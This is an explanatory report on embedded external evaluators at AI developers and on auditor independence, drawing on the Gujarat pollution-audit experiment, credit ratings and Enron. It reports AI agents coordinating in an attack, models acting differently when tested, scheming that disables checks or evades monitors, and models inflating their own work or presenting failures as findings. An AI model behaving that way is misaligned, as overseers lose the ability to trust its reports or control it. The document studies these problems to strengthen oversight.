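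In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing only the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. The attack arose much earlier in development, and until recently outside evaluators often received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

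Apollo seems right about the final model. A test of the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol might have revealed some tendency to cheat, but it would not have shown what hundreds of agents without guardrails would do once they could message each other. The attack would also have happened before OpenAI had a finished version of the unreleased model to hand over.

It is less certain that embedded evaluators would have stopped the attack. TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers believe a permanent outside presence could have. But OpenAI's staff had employee-level access, and the attack went ahead anyway. An outsider would have had to look at the right logs during the right week, understand them, and reach someone with the authority to halt the test. Apollo also has some interest in the conclusion, since it does this kind of work. The incident strongly supports giving auditors access to internal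 systems, but it is weaker evidence that access alone is enough.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI programmes

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets, and that Anthropic then became more open.

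Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. It is building three tiers of evaluators:

- **First tier.** Evaluators make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- **Middle tier.** Evaluators receive more information and may publish without approval, apart from redactions, which they may challenge in public.
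- **Top tier.** Evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is the only one so far.

The evaluators with the least access also have the least freedom to publish, which is slightly odd because they have the least confidential information to reveal. Anthropic says these partnerships are at an early stage and that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review.

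OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and it describes the work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | Reuters reports no fixed term | Four months; Apollo gave no start date |
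| Systems opened | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, records of training runs, monitoring systems |
| What stays closed | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may also withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility |
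| Access to employees | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Only employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest names |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
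| Freedom to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports; findings from conversations with staff need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |

Both companies have given up the right to suppress a finding because it is embarrassing, and both let the evaluator tell readers that something is missing. OpenAI keeps more control over the evidence because it can redact "confidential information", which could cover most of what happens inside an AI company. Anthropic has to fit each redaction into a category it named beforehand.

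The rule on conversations could also matter considerably. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend to speed up a training run. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitor's logs or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company against rumours, and a careful auditor would look for a second source anyway. But Apollo may have no right to see the logs, and then the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

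The other three organisations at OpenAI have different tasks, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes without giving staff numbers or durations.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints and read the monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR can report on the company's risks, incidents and practices generally.

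Transluce, an AI research organisation, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, will analyse models during training. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that this looks much like contract work. That seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but an external audit must give people outside the company signed conclusions.

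### Critics, and the companies' answers

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected to OpenAI's terms. She said the four organisations had very narrow scopes, only two seemed really able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably deter the person an auditor most wants to hear from, a worried employee who doesn't want a manager to know.

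OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company for a formal statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. All of this may be true, but it doesn't answer the main complaint that assessors have less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read Slack would find it hard to do the job. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and also say plainly that it falls short of the promise.

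The dispute became more heated because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees in October. The three said they feared OpenAI was backing away from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. He said embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access and are not just hired for a specific job.

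OpenAI says publicly that the November agreements are a first phase, give real access, and support its commitments under the White House Accord. Boise State Public Radio's report doesn't include the company's reason for the dismissals or establish that the three lost their jobs over their work with evaluators. The criticism of the agreements doesn't depend on that, because anyone can compare their terms with what Altman promised. The effect on other staff is harder to judge, but employees who saw a colleague with close ties to outside investigators lose his job may be more careful about what they tell the next auditor, whatever OpenAI's reason was.

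The main criticism of Anthropic's arrangement is that the METR group is too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, and Krell replied that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the METR group to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, however, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

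Krell has a point, and it applies equally to Apollo's six people at OpenAI. A small team can still do useful work if it picks its questions well and reports what it didn't reach. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts the ability to notice when a test has failed as part of that expertise. Having enough people to do the work would be a reasonable fifth requirement.

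### Testing a developer's claims one by one

To address the problem of volume, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify each of a developer's safety claims. Apollo's focus is scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals the developer didn't intend. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), also by Apollo, narrows this to subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. It sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely, and the OpenAI pilot tests versions of all four.

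1. *Training did not reward subversion.* The evaluator reads training data and reward records and looks for cases where a model got a higher score by, for example, disabling a check. A single clear case is enough to disprove the claim if it stands without any qualification.
2. *Strong tests do not bring out subversion.* The evaluator reviews the developer's tests and runs others, including ones in which people deliberately try to provoke the model. The result depends on how hard they try, so the report has to describe the effort.
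3. *No model has attempted subversion during internal use.* The evaluator searches the transcripts of models at work inside the company, starting with those that the monitors flagged.
4. *Someone would notice the reasoning behind an attempt.* The evaluator checks whether the model's written reasoning is readable and whether the monitors actually catch suspicious passages, perhaps by planting some.

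The claims support one another. If the fourth is false, finding nothing in a search under the third means very little, because the model could have planned something in a form nobody could read.

The third claim is the hardest to confirm. If attempts occur at a rate *p*, an evaluator who reads *n* randomly chosen transcripts has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of seeing none. Setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, so lower rates remain plausible even when the evaluator finds no attempts. After 10,000 clean transcripts, the true rate could still be around 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 attempts in a company whose agents carry out a million tasks. This calculation also assumes the evaluator recognises every attempt. An honest evaluator would therefore report the number of transcripts read and the rate they rule out, rather than claim that no attempts took place.

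This method avoids part of the problem with compliance audits, in which a developer can protect itself by promising little. Apollo fixes the four claims in advance, so the public learns something if a developer won't make one of them. Each claim also determines what access the evaluator needs, so the evaluator can justify asking for a particular file and more easily explain a developer's refusal to readers.

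The main disadvantage of checking specific claims is that evaluators may miss problems that no claim covers. For example, an evaluator checking whether training rewarded subversion has no particular reason to ask whether a thousand agents can find the same message board. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI limits its access to agreed claims, models and periods, so Apollo may not be free to investigate unexpected findings. METR's assessment at OpenAI is more exploratory, but it covers only one training run. An audit programme probably needs both kinds of assessment. Apollo calls its principles a minimal starting point and warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers ignore the findings when making decisions.

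Charnock and colleagues would go further than a four-month pilot. They recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating a serious concern. They would begin with how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. A rival could save months of work by learning how a company trains its models, and details of the safeguards could help an attacker get around them. In October, AI companies also worried that evaluators might take what they learned to a competitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key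 that gave access to public models, and later somebody systematically probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator holding several companies' internal documents would be a valuable target.

Evaluators have secrets too, such as their test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that any arrangement has to protect both sides. Embedded evaluators are harder to protect because they work on the company's own machines, where OpenAI or Anthropic could in principle see what they search for. The contract should therefore specify who may read the search logs.

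The most obvious protection is to keep the material in the building. METR and Redwood tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, when each sent one researcher to review the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They still found several vulnerabilities in three weeks, so strict physical rules don't seem to prevent useful work. Charnock and colleagues count this physical control as an advantage of embedding, since a company can control its own offices and computers better than it can control a copy of its data elsewhere.

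The rules on publication were a much bigger problem. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and they could not independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers couldn't tell how much was missing. Both organisations said they expected more openness in future, and the October and November agreements improve on these terms by letting evaluators discuss redactions.

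The Illinois Act allows limits on note-taking, which seem harder to justify than keeping documents on site. An auditor who signs a finding may have to defend it a year later and can't do so from memory. The company could instead keep the auditor's notes on its premises, in a locked room or on an encrypted device, and promise not to read or destroy them.

Some information is both a trade secret and evidence about risk. Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR, although Brundage and colleagues include architecture in full white-box access. This could matter for Apollo's fourth claim, because architecture partly determines whether a model reasons in readable text or in numbers that no person can follow, and whether monitors would notice a plan to deceive. Apollo suggests that an independent party review the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. METR could then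 examine the architecture and report whether the reasoning is readable, without describing the design. Readers would have to take METR's answer largely on trust, so they would need to know whether it had any reason to please the company.

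## Why the auditor must be separate from the developer

A developer can get a misleadingly good test result without falsifying any numbers. Suppose it tests its own payments agent, which must take no more than 1 unauthorised action per 1,000 tasks. The developer can choose tidy invoices from familiar suppliers, schedule the test just after a repair, and decide how many times to run it and which runs to report. It can defend each of these choices. For example, developers sometimes do have to repeat a test because a run crashed.

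Simply repeating a test can make its score uninformative. Suppose half of all payments agents are good and take an average of 0.5 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks, while the other half are bad and take an average of 2. Each test has 1,000 tasks, and an agent passes if it takes at most one unauthorised action. A good agent passes 91% of the time and a bad one 41%. A customer who hears that an agent passed can therefore be 69% sure it is good, up from 50% before the test.

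If every developer instead runs the test five times and reports the best result, practically all the good agents pass, but so do 93% of the bad ones. A customer who knows about this practice learns almost nothing from a pass, which leaves them only 52% sure that the agent is good. Customers who don't know about it will trust the score too much. Honest developers also lose, because nobody can tell their single run from a rival's best of five.

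A developer could fix the number of runs in advance, but somebody who doesn't gain from a good score would still have to check that it kept to the plan.

### When honesty pays

An outside auditor may have something to gain too. Suppose the agent fails the test and the client would much rather hear that it passed. If the auditor reports a false pass, there is a chance *p* that someone finds out, and the auditor then suffers a loss *L* in fines and lost business. If the auditor reports the failure, the chance of losing the client rises by *q*, and the client is worth *V* in future profit. An auditor who cares only about money reports honestly if

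*pL* > *qV*.

Say the auditor makes $300,000 a year from this client and hopes to keep it for five more years, so *V* is $1.5 million. An honest fail raises the chance of losing the client by 60 percentage points, which costs the auditor $900,000 on average. A false pass has a 5% chance of being caught, which would cost the auditor $6 million, so its expected cost is $300,000. On average, the auditor is therefore $600,000 better off giving a false pass than an honest fail.

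| Situation | Expected cost of a false pass | Expected cost of an honest fail | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $300,000 | $900,000 | False pass |
| The loss from getting caught doubles to $12 million | $600,000 | $900,000 | False pass |
| Re-tests raise the chance of getting caught to 20% | $1.2 million | $900,000 | Honest fail |
| The same re-tests, but the auditor also makes $500,000 a year from consulting for the client | $1.2 million | $2.4 million | False pass |
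| The client has no say in who audits it | $300,000 | $0 | Honest fail |

In this example, doubling the penalty isn't enough because auditors are rarely caught. Taking away the client's power to replace the auditor works even with the original penalty. The consulting row shows that a rule that works for a small client may fail for a large one.

The model leaves out conscience, though many auditors would report the failure whatever the consequences for themselves. It also assumes that the client can't bribe the auditor. But it gives a rough idea of what to change, and researchers in India have tested a combination of such changes on real auditors.

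### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to get an environmental audit every year from an auditor they choose and pay. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules otherwise look strict. Auditors need recertification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off an auditor who files a false report.

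*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, then a little under $500. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

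- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Central payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
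- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

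Under the old system, the auditors' reports were unreliable. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors seem to have invented figures low enough to pass but not so low that they looked odd. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

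The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, while the back-checks put only 14% there.

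Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely high readings at old-system plants. Capping those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think the readings were real.

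The way the regulator enforced its limits probably explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Closure warnings and orders to cut off power made up less than 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit by less than half, but over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits gave plants a reason to reduce pollution only if the plants expected the regulator to act on the results.

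The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system got the same package. There is weaker evidence, from comparisons that were not randomised, for two parts: the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution at new-system plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations just when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. Auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check at an old-system plant also became more accurate at such plants. There is no separate evidence for random assignment of auditors or central payment, the parts that matter most to the argument about independence.

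Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on one another. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs will still be tempted to make up readings, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe. This seems plausible, so copying one part and expecting the full result would be risky. They also caution that they measured only two years and that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

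In AI auditing, a second team can re-run a test of the payments agent, much as the colleges re-measured a chimney. A judgement that a developer's safety framework is adequate is much harder to back-check, because there is no single measurement to repeat.

### Bond ratings and Enron

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a bond is to be repaid, and the company selling the bond usually pays for the rating, which creates a conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities built from bundles of loans, that later collapsed. In a study cited by Duflo and colleagues, John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams within one agency. The team that monitored CDOs after they had been rated made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and the difference between the two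 teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by bond issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, as the model predicts when *V* rises. Neither study was an experiment, so other differences between the teams or agencies may explain part of the results, but both are consistent with the findings from Gujarat.

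Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships that it kept off its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged the accounts. Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as the investigation began, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing public companies.

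Andersen lost almost everything when it was caught, and that risk hadn't prevented the failure. One reason may be that most of the people who lost their jobs had never worked on Enron, while those who handled the account benefited directly from keeping it. Another is that the auditors may not have seen themselves as dishonest. The psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues argued both before and after the scandal that people deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, heavy penalties will have less effect than the model implies, because auditors who believe their own favourable judgement don't worry about getting caught. The Gujarat results suggest that incentives can still change what auditors report, although it is much harder to invent a reading unconsciously than to wrongly approve a complicated set of accounts.

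Accounting researchers still disagree about whether consulting income makes auditors more lenient, so Enron is better evidence of how much harm the conflict of interest can do than of how often it does harm. The US Congress responded to Enron in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. In the terms of the model, this raised *p* and *L* and lowered *V*. It did little about *q* because companies still chose their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but the Act did not include this requirement.

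### When a model grades its own work

Developers often use AI models to grade the output of other models, because there is too much for people to read. If the grader is the developer's own model, the developer is still evaluating itself, even if no employee interferes. The model has no financial stake in the result, but it may still score its own outputs too highly.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six recent models did on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If Epoch had let them do the grading, it could have wrongly concluded that they were ready to replace people who did the work better.

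*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a related problem from an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave other models too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A grader that makes the same kind of mistake could easily give such a report full marks.

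In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains. Owen and Bye answer the title's question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

*LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* describes a way to measure self-preference, a model's bias toward its own output, in which the model scores summaries of the same article from 1 to 5. If GPT-4 gives a rival's summary 2 and its own 3, the rival's share is 2/(2+3), or 0.4, where 0.5 would mean no preference. A share below 0.5 proves little on its own, because GPT-4's summary might be better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that the bias remains in studies that account for quality, and that models also favour others from the same family.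 A developer therefore can't fix the problem by having one of its models grade another.

The cause of this bias is less clear. A model may recognise its own text, find it familiar, or write in the style it considers best. The safety score is too high in each case, but the cause affects the remedy, because removing the author's name won't help if the grader is responding to style. The bias may also be stronger when a model judges something it has just done than when it judges stored examples. If so, a standard test of the grader would understate the bias.

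Using another company's model may help, but it won't necessarily remove the bias. Futurism's *New Research Finds That ChatGPT Secretly Has a Deep Anti-Human Bias* describes a study in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 chose between products, films and scientific papers by comparing a description written by a person with one written by an AI. The models consistently preferred the AI's descriptions, while thirteen human research assistants preferred them only slightly. These models are old, and the effect may differ in current ones, but a grader from a rival company could still be too generous to AI-written work in general.

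Some evidence favours the developers. Epoch AI ran GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, on models released between 2023 and 2025 and compared the results with the developers' published scores. Most matched closely, so systematic exaggeration seems to have been rare. GPQA has fixed correct answers, which leaves a grader little room for favouritism, and anyone with access to a model can repeat the test. In the model's terms, *p* is high. The result is reassuring about public benchmarks, but it doesn't extend to private safety tests that outsiders can't repeat.

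AI graders are still useful if someone checks their work. Suppose a grading model reads 10,000 of the payments agent's tasks and counts 9 unauthorised actions, or 0.9 per 1,000, just within the limit. Outside auditors then reread 2,000 of those tasks, chosen at random, and find 8, or 4 per 1,000. From this sample, they can tell that the grader's count is far too low.

### What insiders can do

Employees usually know the system best and see its problems first. The bond-rating evidence also supports using insiders as auditors. The more accurate team at the agency Griffin and Tang studied was internal, though it was further than the rating team from the business of selling ratings.

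A company can ignore or silence its own staff. Raji and colleagues recount that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products. Facebook reportedly suppressed the findings of its own researchers who warned about bias and misinformation campaigns. In both cases insiders raised concerns early but could neither tell the public nor make the company act.

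Internal reviewers may also choose the questions that are easiest to answer. Critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue of concentrating on narrow measures of fairness while giving less attention to privacy, misinformation or whether the product worked. Raji and colleagues add that internal reviewers tend to focus on the concerns of customers and regulators. For example, a company that sells software to the police will naturally consult officers but may never consult the people they stop.

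A formal internal audit function is meant to reduce these problems. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe it as a team that checks a company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board. Its head proposes which parts of the company to examine, and the board approves the plan. The team should have unrestricted access to internal information. The internal auditing profession dates back to the 1930s, and internal audit is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

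Internal auditors at an AI developer could examine a model, the systems around it, or the company's governance. A model audit might check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do. A systems audit might check who can copy the model's weights and whether logs record what people do with it. A governance audit might check whether the safety committee can actually stop a release. Gomez and colleagues think model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities but cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longer, but a company with excellent committees can still release a dangerous model, so the researchers see value in combining all three.

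Employees are less likely than outside auditors to leak secrets but may find it harder to be independent. A mixed audit team, with an internal head and outside specialists, lets the company limit its most sensitive material to a few people while still bringing in outside judgement.

Gomez and colleagues present internal audit as a complement to outside review because the two have covered different things. At the end of 2025, outside evaluators mostly tested particular abilities and safeguards, and there was little evidence that anyone was checking governance or whether companies followed their own safety frameworks. The Illinois Act and the embedded evaluators of 2026 have started to address this. Internal auditors can still move faster, because a permanent team can review each new model without negotiating a new contract, and leading developers were releasing a major model roughly every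 110 days.

The two kinds of audit can also check each other. Suppose internal auditors find in March that staff skipped 3 of 40 required tests, and the board orders managers to run them. In September, an external auditor repeats some of the internal team's work, confirms that staff ran the missing tests, and looks for skipped tests the internal team missed. If the internal work proves reliable, the external auditor can spend more time on difficult questions. If the March finding had instead never reached the board, the external auditor would have found a reporting failure more serious than the skipped tests.

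Reporting to the board protects internal auditors from the managers they examine, but only as far as the board is independent of those managers. Gomez and colleagues cite a warning by the researcher Jonas Schuett that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. An internal auditor at such a company might discover that the chief executive had overruled a failed safety test, and would have to report it to a board the chief executive controls.

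## Who chooses, pays and disciplines the auditors

An outside auditor is in much the same position as that internal auditor if the chief executive decides whether to renew the auditor's contract. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

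Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, so an evaluator that offends one may not get access to its next model. Even an evaluator funded entirely by donations would feel this pressure, and a legal right of access would relieve it more than a bigger budget would.

### Selection and length of engagement

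The developer chooses its auditor under both the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act. The federal bill limits the choice to licensed IVOs for adequacy assessments, but a developer could still look for the most lenient one.

A regulator could assign auditors instead, perhaps by lottery, as the researchers did in Gujarat. This is harder in AI because evaluators specialise. SecureBio assesses biological risks, Apollo mostly looks for deception, and Transluce studies the internal workings of models. The regulator would therefore have to draw from the auditors qualified for each job, and at present there may be only one or two.

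An auditor who stays for years gets to know the company's systems but also comes to depend on the income. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes making assessors rotate after a set period, as the United Kingdom does with the auditors of listed companies.

Rotation works best if the client can neither end the engagement early nor extend it. A maximum term does little if the client can dismiss the auditor at any time. With a fixed term, the auditor has no future business with that client to protect. It may still want work from other developers, though, and there are so few of them that a reputation for strictness would spread quickly.

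California's SB 813 and the IVO provisions of the federal bill set no maximum term. They also don't appear to stop a developer from replacing its auditor after an unfavourable report. A modest safeguard would be to make the developer explain the change to the regulator and let the outgoing auditor comment.

### Who pays

At the start of 2026, organisations that assess AI were funded by donations and by payments from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to fund them but recommend none, because there is very little evidence about how well they work.

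| Who pays | Who could cut off the money after an unwelcome finding | What the payer wants |
|---|---|---|
| The audited developer | The developer | A good result at a low price |
| A pooled industry fund | Developers acting together, or one that leaves the fund | Public trust in the industry |
| Government | Legislators and ministers | Depends on who is in office |
| An insurer | The insurer, which would usually welcome the warning | An accurate estimate of the losses it covers |
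| Donors | The donors | Usually safety, but each donor has its own aims |

If the developer pays, lawmakers can at least regulate the fee. SB 813 forbids IVOs to accept fees that depend on the result, and the federal bill has the same rule for compliance audits. This prevents a developer from offering $500,000 for a pass and $300,000 for a fail, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. In the earlier example, a false pass earned the auditor more even though the fee didn't depend on the result.

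SB 813 also allows an IVO to accept payment at "reasonable market rates". In principle, this should rule out inflated fees that are really rewards, and also fees too low to cover the work, which were the problem in Gujarat. The rule will be difficult to apply while there is hardly any market to take the rate from.

Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, leading AI companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent non-profit would use it to select and pay assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at 2025 levels would have been about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. Koivula and Tlaie note that this is roughly what the large American companies in the S&P 500 index pay on average for auditing. But a developer that rents its computers would pay little under this formula, because it has little capital spending,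 even if its models are just as powerful.

No single developer could dismiss an assessor under this plan, but one could still threaten to stop contributing. Developers would also share an interest in keeping the fund from favouring assessors who repeatedly recommend that everyone delay their releases. A compulsory levy would deal with the threat to leave, and a board that the companies don't control would help counter this shared interest. In June 2026, Anthropic, which would pay into such a scheme, called for government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the proposal.

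Government funding removes the developer's leverage over the auditor but gives leverage to politicians, who may cut the budget of an agency whose findings embarrass them. Government funding can also pay for a lot of expertise. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, more than METR and Apollo's combined staff.

Insurers have paid for safety inspections before. James and Chase Malackowski recount in The Korea Times that in 1894, when electrical faults were burning down buildings, an insurance investigator opened the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. An insurer loses money when an auditor misses a fault, so it has good reason to want accurate findings, but only about losses it would have to cover. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, a $600 million accident and a $60 billion catastrophe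 cost the insurer the same. It will therefore care most about fairly common, medium-sized losses, while frontier audits mainly address rare and enormous ones. Some insurers have also asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, which would leave them no reason to pay for measuring those risks. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance will work as an incentive only if the law makes developers liable for the harm.

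Donations have kept several evaluators going, but Koivula and Tlaie call them unpredictable and too small to support a whole profession. An evaluator with generous donors can afford to lose a client but may find it harder to lose a donor, who may own shares in an AI company. Both SB 813 and the federal bill therefore provide for IVOs to report their funding sources.

In theory, auditors would probably be most independent if developers paid a compulsory levy and the body that collected it also assigned the auditors. The developer would then control neither the payment nor the choice of auditor, but nobody has tried this with AI companies.

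### What California's two laws require

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the IVOs. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

According to a summary of AB 1405 on the legal site Mondaq, from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California, which examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must describe its services, list any certifications and supply a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

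The law bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. For example, a firm that designed a developer's monitoring system could not later audit it. Arthur Andersen had this kind of conflict of interest at Enron. Auditors must also turn down work if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

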